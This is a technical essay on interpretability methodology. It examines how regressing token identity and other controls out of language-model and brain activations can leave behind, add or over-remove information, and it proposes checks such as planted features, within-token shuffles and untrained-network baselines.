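Researchers can control for a long stretch of text without giving every n-gram its own column. Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, represented each word by a static embedding, a vector that doesn't depend on context. They used a linear regression to predict a language model's context vector from these embeddings and kept the residual.

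An additive control sums a separate contribution from each word, so the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of words. It can estimate a phrase's mean without many examples of that phrase. It also preserves more of the activations than a full n-gram control does. The sum of the contributions from "New" and "York" can't represent a fact that holds only for the pair, so that fact can survive in the residual.

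Toneva and colleagues looked for where the brain represents supra-word meaning, their term for meaning that arises from combining words. Their example is "Mary finished the apple", from which we understand that she ate it. They used context vectors from ELMo, an older language model, to predict the brain activity of nine people reading a chapter of a novel in an fMRI scanner. The full vectors predicted activity in all eight language regions they examined. The residual vectors predicted activity in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. They found the same two regions when they replaced ELMo with GPT-2.

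Over-control can't explain the positive result, but the loss of the other six regions is harder to interpret. These regions may respond only to individual words, or the subtraction may have removed some of the composed meaning they respond to. People mostly eat apples, so a static embedding of "apple" probably contains something about eating, and the regression can then predict part of the composed meaning from that single word.

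In *Nature Computational Science*'s *Peer Review Information* for the paper, one referee asked which kinds of meaning the residual vectors encode and whether they could still predict the original word. Another asked for evidence that the vectors capture supra-word meaning at all. The editor accepted that a full answer might need a large separate study.

The same uncertainty affects the null result from a second experiment. Toneva and colleagues recorded eight readers with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and could not detect supra-word meaning. They suggested that the brain may maintain this meaning through a mechanism that MEG doesn't detect well. A referee objected that eight participants were too few to support such a broad conclusion. Over-control is another reason for caution, because the subtraction may have removed the part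 of the composed meaning that MEG could have detected.

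## What token information remains after a linear correction?

Subtracting each token's mean activation makes the tokens' averages equal but leaves every other difference between them. One token's activations may still be more spread out than another's, or may depend differently on position, and a flexible probe can use such differences to identify the token. For some kinds of unit, the subtraction itself adds information about the token to the residual.

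### What equal means guarantee

*LEACE* defines vectors as linearly guarded when no other vectors would give the best linear predictor a higher expected loss, where the loss is convex, such as squared error or the logistic loss. We saw earlier that this happens exactly when the class means are equal, and why equal means are sufficient. The proof that they are also necessary shows that a linear predictor responds only to the means.

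Suppose the best logistic probe for token identity ignores the activation X and always outputs the tokens' overall frequencies. Because this is the best setting, a tiny change to any weight leaves the expected loss the same. For the weights behind token i, which has frequency pᵢ, that condition works out to

pᵢ E[X] = pᵢ E[X | token i]

so token i has the same mean activation as the corpus as a whole. The spread and shape of the activations don't appear in the condition, so the probe's failure tells us nothing about them.

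Suppose two equally common tokens have Gaussian residuals with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 9. A least-squares or logistic probe learns a weight of zero and does no better than chance. But residuals far from zero mostly come from the second token, so a probe that picks the second token whenever the residual is more than 1.57 away from zero is right 74% of the time. With ten independent coordinates like this one, a threshold on the sum of their squares is right 99% of the time. Differences in spread are probably common in real activations, since the activations for a word with several senses can vary with the sense.

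The restriction to convex losses matters too. If we choose a single cut-off on the raw residual to maximize accuracy, which is not a convex loss, we get a linear rule that guesses the second token above 1.57 and the first below it. This rule is right 62% of the time.

Networks contain nonlinear units, which can make the remaining token information linearly readable again. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If it received the residuals above, its average output would be 0.40 for the first token and 1.20 for the second, so a linear probe on that output could tell the tokens apart. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggests that erasing a concept may therefore not require nonlinear methods. This is reasonable for a component that reads the activation linearly, but a ReLU unit can also use the nonlinear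 information that a linear correction leaves behind.

### Joint effects of two controls

A control set often includes both token and position, each with its own one-hot columns. The prediction is then a token term plus a position term, so any effect specific to a combination of token and position stays in the residual.

Suppose a coordinate has these average values, and all four combinations are equally common:

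| | Early in the text | Late in the text |
|---|---|---|
| "once" | 3 | 1 |
| "then" | 1 | 3 |

Both tokens average 2, and so do both positions, so the regression subtracts 2 everywhere. The residual is 1 for an early "once" or a late "then", and −1 otherwise. Suppose an annotator labels a token as the opening of a fairy tale exactly when it is an early "once". A linear probe predicts this label from the residual with an R² of 0.33, even though we have regressed out token and position, which together determine the label.

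After Houghton and colleagues removed separate word and class terms, their probes could still distinguish noun uses from verb uses.

Giving each combination of token and position its own column removes the joint effect. But GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so this would take over 51 million columns. Most combinations would be too rare for their mean activations to be useful, as with long n-grams.

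### Token information that the subtraction adds

Leakage made phonemes easier to predict after the subtraction in HuBERT's convolutional layer. It happens easily with units that are often exactly zero, such as ReLU units and the latents of most sparse autoencoders.

A unit that outputs 1 on 20% of one token's occurrences and 50% of another's, and 0 otherwise, has token means of 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Raw value | Residual, first token | Residual, second token |
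|---|---|---|---|
| Unit silent | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Unit active | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the two tokens are equally common, the best guess of the token is right 65% of the time from the raw value and every time from the residual, because each of the four residual values occurs with only one token. A linear probe still fails, since the residuals average zero for each token, but a decision tree can identify the token with only three cut-offs. A correction that applies the same map to every activation, as LEACE does, can't add token information in this way, because its output depends only on the activation.

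Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, measured how large the effect can be on ordinary tabular data. In their main test, they treated the prediction target itself as the confound, regressed every feature on it, and trained models to predict the target from the residuals. If the correction had worked, the models could not have predicted the target. They fitted the regressions on the training data only, so the whole-dataset error that Snoek and colleagues described can't explain the results. But computing a test case's residuals still requires that case's own target value, which lets information about the target into the residuals. Token information can enter a language model's corrected activations in the same way, because computing each residual requires knowing the token.

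On ten public datasets, logistic and linear regression got worse after the correction, as they should. Decision trees improved on eight of the datasets, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five.

| Test | Score before correction | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Will a bank customer open a deposit? (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The same, with shuffled features (AUC) | 0.48 | 0.99 |
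| One binary feature, almost balanced across the target (AUC) | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Two binary features from heart patients (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| A random feature rounded to one digit, predicting a random target (R²) | −0.08 | 0.70 |

In the bank data, the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, so the damage would be hard to notice by looking at them. In the heart patient data, the decision tree shrank from 117 nodes to 5.

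In the bank data, the score after correction was almost perfect even when each feature had been shuffled across customers. Shuffling breaks each feature's link to the target, so the rise can't come from removing clutter, because there is no signal left to reveal. After shuffling, the two groups' means differ only by sampling error, but subtracting even slightly different means from a value that is exactly the same in both groups produces two different values, which identify the group.

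Skewed features can also cause leakage, even without exact zeros or rounding. Hamdan and colleagues also tried to detect ADHD in 126 people from 6,016 continuous features of their speech. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised a random forest's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, was mainly responsible. Correcting for it alone gave an AUC of 0.91, or 0.84 with shuffled features, so most of the apparent success could be leakage. The subtraction had shifted skewed distributions away from each other, which made the groups easier to separate. In simulations with skewed features unrelated to the target, the effect grew with the number of features, and an activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

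*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a milder case. Regressing out sex, age and education should have weakened the predictions but slightly improved them, which the paper attributes to leakage.

Using the target as the confound is an extreme test. When Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounds with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the target, they saw possible leakage on five of the ten datasets. None of these experiments used language models. Dense activations are rarely exactly zero, so I expect the risk to be greatest for sparse latents and ReLU units. Activations saved at low numerical precision may also be vulnerable, because their values fall on a grid, like those of the rounded feature.

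### What nonlinear probes recover

Studies of concept erasure show that a linear correction can miss a lot of information even without leakage. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used a linear method to remove gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT representations. A kernel classifier could still predict gender afterwards with over 99% accuracy.

A kernel classifier is a linear classifier applied to an expanded list of features, such as the coordinates and their squares and products. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the average square is 1 for one token and 9 for the other, so a linear rule on the squares can separate the two tokens.

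The natural next step is to erase the concept in the expanded space. Ravfogel and colleagues did this for gender, which protected it against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it. To see why, suppose that one token's residual is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the other's is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The two residuals have the same average and the same average square, but a probe that checks whether the residual is exactly −1 or 1 will still identify the token every time.

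More recent methods try to match the whole distribution across classes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) searches for a projection after which the vectors of each class are distributed alike, though it still describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Its objective sums a comparison over every pair of classes, so the number of comparisons rises from one for a binary attribute to about 1.3 billion when each token in GPT-2's vocabulary is a class.

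Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several earlier erasure methods, most of them built to resist nonlinear probes, on biographies labelled by gender and tweets labelled by race. They tried to predict gender or race from the erased representations with a range of nonlinear classifiers and kept the highest accuracy. In the main comparisons on BERT, that accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above always guessing the larger group, even for the best earlier method. Token-mean subtraction is not built to resist nonlinear probes, so it would be optimistic to expect it to leave less information.

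### What success on the residual proves

A linear probe can succeed on the residual only by using information that varies between occurrences of the same token, but a nonlinear probe may succeed just by identifying the token.

For example, suppose that "loan" and "river" are equally common, and that passages about finance contain 90% of the occurrences of "loan" and 10% of the occurrences of "river". The network responds only to the word, and the residuals have variances of 1 for "loan" and 9 for "river". A nonlinear probe that predicts "finance" when the residual is within 1.57 of zero identifies the word 74% of the time and correctly classifies whether the passage is about finance 69% of the time. In the earlier example with three tokens, an activation that did track the passage also gave 69% accuracy after the subtraction.

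Both errors occur together here, as they do with "bank" and "tree". A researcher could remove whatever the network had learned about how financial the two words are, then mistake the remaining token information for evidence that the network computes over context.

As a check, we can shuffle the residuals among the occurrences of each token, separately in the training and test data, and retrain the probe. This preserves each token's distribution of residuals but breaks the link between residuals and their passages. In the example, the probe would still score 69%, which shows that it is only detecting words. If the original score is clearly higher than the shuffled one, the probe must be using something that varies between passages.

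Shuffling within tokens matters because shuffling across the whole corpus can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, a feature had two peaks in one confound group and a narrow cluster in the other. The correction moved the cluster between the peaks, which raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffling across groups gave a score of about zero after the correction, which would have suggested that nothing had leaked, while shuffling within groups reproduced the whole rise. Hamdan and colleagues say they know of no procedure that rules out leakage for certain. The check is also useless for a token that occurs only once.

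### Would a nonlinear correction be better?

Replacing the linear regression with a more flexible model changes nothing if token identity is the only input. The token's mean is already the best prediction of its activations under squared error, so with enough data a neural network would learn to predict the same mean. A flexible model does help with combinations of inputs, because a network given both token and position could learn the four averages for "once" and "then", and the residual would no longer predict the fairy-tale label. But the network would still subtract a single value for each combination, so differences in spread and the telltale zeros would remain.

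We could also divide each residual by its token's standard deviation. Both tokens in the Gaussian example would then have a variance of 1, and no probe could separate them. But in the example of the unit that is often zero, the first token's residuals become −0.5 and 2 and the second's become −1 and 1, so each value still identifies its token. Rescaling can also remove something the network learned. If "bank" has widely spread activations because the network distinguishes loans from rivers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of that distinction.

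Removing all token information requires making the representation statistically independent of the token, so that no probe can recover it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder to do this. The encoder maps each activation to a new vector, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from that vector and the concept's label. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the vector and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the vector doesn't have to encode the concept. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, the vector retains as much information about the activation as any representation independent of the concept could.

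The method did well on the biographies. With BERT, a classifier could predict gender from the new vectors with about 56% accuracy, where always guessing "male" gives 54%. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession was about 74%, compared with 56% for the version of Akbari and colleagues' method that also doesn't use profession labels. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach the ideal conditions. The concepts in these erasure studies had between two and four values, so we don't know whether any of the methods would work on a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

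Even a perfect version would not prevent over-control. Let g be any prediction of a feature f from a representation that is independent of the token t. Then g has zero covariance with E[f | t], the feature's average for each token, so it can match only the part of f that varies within tokens. That part has a share 1 − η² of the variance, which gives

R² ≤ 1 − η²

In the three-token example, this limits every probe to an R² of 0.57, even if the network represents finance perfectly. For a feature that depends only on the token, the limit is zero. Subtracting token means already imposes this limit on linear probes, and independence extends it to nonlinear ones. A nonlinear correction can therefore fix under-control, but it can't restore information that the linear correction removed.

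Simai and colleagues assume in their theory that the concept is independent of everything worth preserving, and they note that otherwise no method can both erase the concept and keep the rest intact. They simulated violations of this assumption using data built from three hidden coordinates and a concept with four values. The concept depended on the first coordinate with a strength α between 0 and 1. At every strength, a neural network predicted the concept from the vectors after erasure no better than chance. Erasure preserved the two unrelated coordinates almost perfectly, but the first became steadily harder to recover as α rose.

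Their set-up implies that the concept accounts for 0.86α² of the first coordinate's variance. A probe on a vector fully independent of the concept could therefore recover at most 78% of the coordinate's variance at α = 0.5, and at most 14% at α = 1. Simai and colleagues consider this gradual loss desirable, which makes sense if the goal is to keep gender out of a hiring decision. But the same loss is over-control if the concept is token identity and the first coordinate is something the network learned about words.

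## If a probe falls to chance after residualization, was the feature absent or removed?

Chance accuracy on the residual is evidence that a feature was absent only if the subtraction would have left the feature detectable. If the controls completely determine the label, the subtraction removes everything a linear probe could use to predict it, so the probe falls to chance on every network. If they determine it only partly, we can estimate how much of the probe's score should remain if the feature was present, and compare that with the score we measure.

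### A control that equals the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 40 layers, has distinct representations for three types of reasoning. They took 250 tasks from each of three datasets and labelled every task with the type of reasoning its dataset was meant to test.

| Dataset | Label | Task | Answer options |
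|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Apply rules and conditions to a passage | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Answer a science question | 4 |
| αNLI | Abductive | Pick the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

They probed the activation at the last token of the prompt. Every prompt ended with the same words, so differences between tasks could reach this activation only through the model's attention to earlier tokens. A linear probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

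Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict the layer 32 activations from the number of answer options, the length of the model's response and a one-hot code for the dataset. A probe on the residual was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format accounts for all of the separation.

But the dataset code and the label contain the same information. Every LogiQA task is deductive, every ARC task is inductive and every αNLI task is abductive, so the label's variance lies entirely between datasets (η² = 1). Without a penalty, the regression leaves all three datasets with the same mean activation, so no linear probe trained with a convex loss can beat a constant guess. The option count adds nothing, because the dataset determines it. Response length varies within a dataset, but the residuals average zero over each dataset whatever else the regression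 includes. The ridge penalty would leave about 0.4% of each dataset's mean with a penalty of 1.

Suppose one network computes the type of reasoning and stores it as 1, 2 or 3 in some coordinate. Another network only detects vocabulary and stores 1 for logic passages, 2 for science questions and 3 for pairs of observations. The coordinate has the same values in both networks, and the subtraction sets them all to zero. It was therefore practically certain, before anyone ran the model, that the probe would fall to chance. Hamdan and colleagues used this same set-up, with the prediction target as the confound, to test whether a correction works, and Sahoo and colleagues' regression passes that test.

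The experiment does show that we can't separate reasoning type from source in this collection of tasks. This undermines the original 100% accuracy, especially since a probe for the source also reached 100%. Sahoo and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both accuracies side by side. But they go too far when they call the geometry entirely an artefact of format, because a model with a perfect representation of reasoning type would have produced the same numbers.

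They acknowledge in their limitations section that the dataset code may have removed genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only option count and response length, but leave this to future work. I expect the probe would still score high after that. Option count separates αNLI from the other two datasets, but the probe was still nearly perfect when they restricted it to LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options. A high score still wouldn't show whether the dataset code removed genuine signal, because LogiQA and ARC also differ in vocabulary and subject.

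Response length is a questionable control in any case. The model writes its response after computing the activation, so if deduction takes more steps than induction, regressing out length removes a consequence of the reasoning. (The result for option count is also puzzling. They report that it predicts the type with 33.3% accuracy, but a rule that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four is right on 500 of the 750 tasks.)

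Geneticists have the same problem when they process each biological condition on its own plate. *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* points out that this makes biological and technical effects impossible to distinguish. The team instead used several plates for each person, so they could estimate both effects. Differences between people accounted for a median of 8% of the variance, and differences between plates for 4%. The equivalent for reasoning would be to use several datasets for each type of reasoning, or different types within one dataset, which Sahoo and colleagues also propose.

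### Reasoning traces and steering

Besides the regression, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type of reasoning, such as applying a known rule step by step for deduction. They used the same model to turn both into vectors, then assigned each piece of reasoning to the closest description. The assigned type matched the dataset's type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They take this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets.

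The match is weak, but if most of the 750 tasks were counted, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the written reasoning does differ between datasets. The difference might come from subject matter rather than strategy. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that handwritten descriptions could miss subtle differences. A model could also represent which type of problem it was given and still solve every type the same way.

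The steering experiment added a vector to the layer 32 activations while the model retried tasks it had got wrong. The vector pointed from the mean activation for one reasoning type to the mean for another. The model recovered 40.0% of the tasks, compared with an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same length. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to 5 of the 20 random vectors doing at least as well.

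The random vectors are a valuable control, because a recovery of 40% would look impressive without them. But the experiment is weak evidence of absence. It used at most 15 tasks, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one task. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the steering vector had to outperform all of them to reach significance. The steering vector also contained all the other differences between the datasets, which could hide any effect of reasoning type.

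### Removing what word associations predict

In other studies, the controls only partly overlap with the label. Gurnee and Tegmark showed that a linear probe on Llama-2's activations can predict where a place is, or when a historical figure died, from the name alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of this information is already in static embeddings, which summarize the words each word tends to occur with.

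Barenholtz used the original 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings. A ridge regression then predicted the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B from these averages. Subtracting the predictions removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's score.

| | R² of raw activations | R² of static embeddings | Difference | R² after the subtraction |
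|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude and longitude | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.22–0.29 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, latitude and longitude | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.42–0.50 | 0.20–0.28 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.42–0.50 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.29–0.33 |

The ranges for static embeddings come from two sets, GloVe and Word2Vec. The "difference" column is a calculation from the published scores, and it nearly matches what Barenholtz measured after the subtraction. As in the three-token example, a residualized activation's score on the raw label is what the activation adds to the control's own score. Barenholtz found that appending the static embeddings to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the two together score about the same as the activations alone. The subtraction should then cost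 the probe about as much as the static embeddings score by themselves. (The match is only approximate because these are ridge probes scored on new names.)

For year of death, the score falls by 0.45 to 0.49 in both models, although Llama-2 predicts the year better. The size of the drop reflects how well static embeddings predict the year and is almost no evidence of how either network represents it.

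Barenholtz ran two nulls to test whether the probe's score would fall no matter what was removed. The variance-matched null deletes random directions until it has removed as much variance as the real subtraction did. A random direction in Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations carries 1/4,096 of the variance on average, so removing a quarter of the variance takes about 1,000 of them. The shuffled null repeats the regression after giving each name the static embedding of a different name. Both left the probe's score almost unchanged, so the drop after the real subtraction depends on the content of the static embeddings and on each one being matched to the right name.

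#### When R² is almost zero but the feature is still there

Barenholtz also regressed out a one-hot code for each place's country, or for each historical figure's century of death. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the activation variance for places and under 4% for the historical figures. R² fell to 0.01 or less for latitude, longitude and year of death in both models.

Despite that result, the residual still contained some information about location, since a new probe could use it to order places within their countries. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then computed the correlation r between them.

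| Correlation within countries or centuries | Raw activations | Code removed | Code and static embeddings removed | Code and random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
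| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The two measures agree once we account for how little the label varies within groups. Differences between countries make up 96% of the variance in latitude, so a probe on the residual can reach an R² of at most 0.04. A correlation of 0.55 within countries corresponds to an R² of 0.55² × 0.04, or about 0.01, which is the reported value. Differences between centuries make up 99.6% of the variance in year of death, so the maximum R² for that label is 0.004.

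The correlations for places are higher after the subtraction than before, although the raw activations already contained the information. The original probe probably mostly learned to separate countries, which account for nearly all the variance, while the new probe could only reduce its error by ordering places within countries.

The last two columns show that static embeddings also account for some of the order within countries, because removing them reduces that order more than removing random directions with the same variance does. They account for most of the models' already weak ordering of people within centuries.

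### Are word associations a confound or something the network learned?

Barenholtz uses static embeddings as a baseline. They ignore context, so if a probe on a network's activations does no better than a probe on static embeddings, its accuracy can't show that the network has built a map. Static embeddings predict location partly through associations that have little to do with maps. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western place names are closer to American universities such as "purdue", and a probe can use this to estimate longitude roughly.

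However, static embeddings are themselves learned, in GloVe's case from 6 billion tokens of text. A network also has to learn the associations they encode, as we saw with the French cities. Calling these associations "input statistics" confuses the text a network is reading with the corpus it learned from.

In a causal diagram, geography affects which words people write together, and these associations affect both the static embeddings and the network's weights. The static embeddings do not affect the network, but they are a proxy for the route by which it learned geography from text. Schisterman and colleagues' analysis of birth weight implies that controlling for such a proxy hides part of the effect. Subtracting what static embeddings predict is therefore over-control if we want to know whether training taught the network where places are.

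The comparison is fair if we want to know whether the network goes beyond word associations, but the evidence on that is mixed. Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have separate vectors. Its R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B on those places and 0.11 below Llama-2-7B. But Llama-2's median error was about 760 km, compared with about 2,450 km for the article vectors. The article vectors also have an advantage, because they already specify which place is meant, while the network has to identify it from the name.

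Testing a probe on groups absent from its training data is more demanding. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing the average location. With a block of death years held out, R² was 0.11 for Pythia, 0.19 for Llama-2, and negative for all the static vectors tested. This is modest evidence that the networks order people in time in a way that static embeddings don't, though none of the representations generalized well.

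Barenholtz explicitly doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and suggests tests in which the wording suggests a different answer from the facts. A passage about Paris, Texas, would be an example. On either reading, the part of the activations that static embeddings predict is mostly learned. Subtracting that part can't show whether it should be called a map.

### Checks before calling a feature absent

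A researcher whose probe has fallen to chance can run a series of checks, the first of which needs no activations. The general principle comes from *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a guide for brain-imaging researchers. It recommends running the main analysis unchanged on control data with a known answer, including variables that should produce an effect and variables that shouldn't.

#### How well do the controls predict the label?

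*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* is a good model for this check. It predicted drinking from brain scans, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. Before and after correcting for the confounds, it tested how well the scans predicted drinking, how well the scans predicted each confound, and how well each confound alone predicted drinking.

For language models, this means training a classifier to predict the label from the control set alone. The classifier must be tested on new text, because a token that occurs only once in the training data will always "predict" its own label there.

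- If the controls predict the label perfectly, the residual can't count for or against the feature. The researcher needs different data. Sahoo and colleagues' dataset code is in this position.
- If the controls predict part of the label, a linear probe on the residual has a ceiling of 1 − η². It should normally score well below that.
- If the controls predict nothing, subtracting their averages can't have removed the feature, and a fall to chance has some other cause, such as too few examples of each token.

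In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct, a label that is less tied to its controls. In one version, they regressed seven surface features of the text out of the activations. These features are unlikely to determine correctness, so a probe could still succeed on the residual. Even so, Gulati and Wunder caution that the regression may leave nonlinear cues in place and may remove useful meaning along with the surface features.

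A short list of controls can also miss cues to the label in the text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a stricter standard for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A reader who sees only the text should not be able to tell the seen questions from the unseen ones, which rules out taking the two sets from different sources. Braun also compares the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences in the text.

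#### Would any subtraction of this size have the same effect?

We can answer this with the variance-matched and shuffled nulls. If removing random directions also brings the probe to chance, the removal has damaged the activations, and the fall is not evidence about the control set. If regressing out shuffled controls brings the probe to chance, the regression is probably fitting noise, as it will when it has almost as many coefficients as examples. If neither lowers the score, the fall is specific to the control set.

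Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of the random null in *Amnesic Probing*. They deleted directions in BERT's activations that predict a grammatical property and measured how well the model could still predict words. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions | After giving the property back |
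|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 94% | | |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12% | 56% | 93% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7% | 12% | 74% |

Removing grammatical relations does a lot of damage, but removing random directions does nearly as much. The random control matches the number of directions removed but not their variance. Directions that separate words by grammar probably carry more variance than random ones, so Barenholtz's version of the comparison is fairer.

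For the last column, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label for the property they had removed and retrained its output layer. Accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 74%, so the deletion must have removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) attributes this kind of loss to the iterative deletion method and finds that methods based on class means are more precise.

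*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that different nulls address different objections and cannot replace one another. Neither the variance-matched null nor the shuffled null can detect over-control. If we shuffled the dataset codes among Sahoo and colleagues' tasks, the probe would presumably stay near 100%, so the null would give the expected result even though the design had fixed the experiment's outcome.

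*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a similar gap in a test for interpreting sparse autoencoder latents. The test rejected all 16 artificial latents, but deleting the real latents that passed had the expected effect on the model's predictions for only 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The test was informative, but its ability to reject artificial latents was far from enough to establish what a real latent meant.

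Null distributions can also make a result look too certain if they are computed with the correction held fixed. Braun estimated a correction for surface differences, then shuffled the labels and got a p-value of 0.0075. Accounting for uncertainty in the correction raised the p-value to 0.0745. The corresponding safeguard for residualization is to refit the regression for each new split of the data.

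#### Would the procedure find a feature that is known to be there?

To answer this, we can plant an artificial feature in the real activations. We give each token a probability, label each occurrence of that token 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and add a fixed vector to the activations of the occurrences labeled 1. The probabilities set how much the feature overlaps with token identity, and the vector's length sets the feature's strength. We then run the same regression and probe.

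The table gives the expected scores when the raw R² is 0.60 and the probability is high for half the occurrences and low for the rest. These scores follow from the formula for a feature that the network encodes identically for every token.

| Probabilities of a 1 | η² | Expected R² after residualization |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 85% and 15% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 92% and 8% | 0.7 | 0.09 |
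| 97% and 3% | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the real feature has a raw R² of 0.60 and an η² of 0.7. The researcher plants a feature with the same two values many times and looks at how its residualized scores vary.

- If the planted feature usually scores about 0.09 and the real one does too, the subtraction explains the whole loss. There is no reason to think that the network encodes the real feature only as a fact about words.
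- If the planted feature reliably scores about 0.09 and the real one scores 0, the network encodes less of the variation within tokens than a uniform encoding would. The feature may still be present at the level of words.
- If the planted feature's scores are indistinguishable from 0, the experiment couldn't have detected the real feature either, and its chance score means nothing.
- If a planted feature with no overlap also loses much of its score, something other than over-control is at work, such as fitting the regression on too few occurrences.

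Real activations contain other information about each token, so the planted score can differ from the formula's prediction. When it does, the planted score is the better benchmark because it comes from the same activations as the real score.

No one seems to have published this test for token residualization, but researchers in other fields use similar ones. Aguirre-Larracoechea, Hurtado-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays*, corrected blood measurements for the day the laboratory processed them. The correction removed at most 5% of an artificial variable's known effect when the variable was independent of the day, and 16 to 22% when the two were strongly related.

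*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used planted signals to support a claim of absence in a language model. To test their method for estimating how steeply the model's loss grows along a given direction, the researchers first planted a direction along which the loss grew as the fourth power of distance. The method returned an exponent of 4.00. Without this check, failing to find fourth-power growth elsewhere could have meant that the method was broken.

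Planting a feature tests only the kind of encoding the researcher chose. *Certifying What Helps Customer-Return Timing* (2026), which plants signals of varying strength in shopper data, interprets a null result as "no signal in that encoding". A test with a feature planted along a single direction gives little evidence about features that follow a curve, like the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

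#### Can a probe find the feature within single tokens?

We can hold token identity constant instead of subtracting it. Suppose "bank" occurs 400 times in a corpus, half of them in passages about finance. A probe trained on some of these occurrences and tested on the others can't use token identity, because the token is always the same. To combine many tokens, we can sample equal numbers of financial and non-financial occurrences of each one, so that token identity doesn't predict the label.

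If the probe beats chance, the activations carry context-dependent information about the feature, so the feature was not absent. That information may come only from the preceding word, so it helps to repeat the test on occurrences with the same preceding word. If the probe fails but a probe for a planted feature of similar strength succeeds on the same occurrences, the layer probably doesn't encode the contextual part of the feature linearly.

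Either way, the result applies only to tokens that occur with both labels. "Mortgage" may be too rare outside finance to include. If a feature never varies within a token, we have to compare different words. Barenholtz's correlations within countries are the same kind of test, with the country held constant instead of the token.

#### Does an untrained network give the same result?

The last check is to repeat the procedure on a network with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. For the raw scores, we should again test the probe on words that were absent from its training data, so that it can't succeed by memorizing labels. We should test the residualized scores separately, on new occurrences of the training words, because the regression has no mean to subtract for a word it hasn't seen.

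| Raw score on new words | Residualized score | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in the trained network | Higher in the trained network | Training added information about the feature both between words and within them |
| Higher in the trained network | At chance in both | The network learned the feature at least as a fact about words, and the subtraction removed it |
| Similar in both | Higher in the trained network | Training added information that varies with context |
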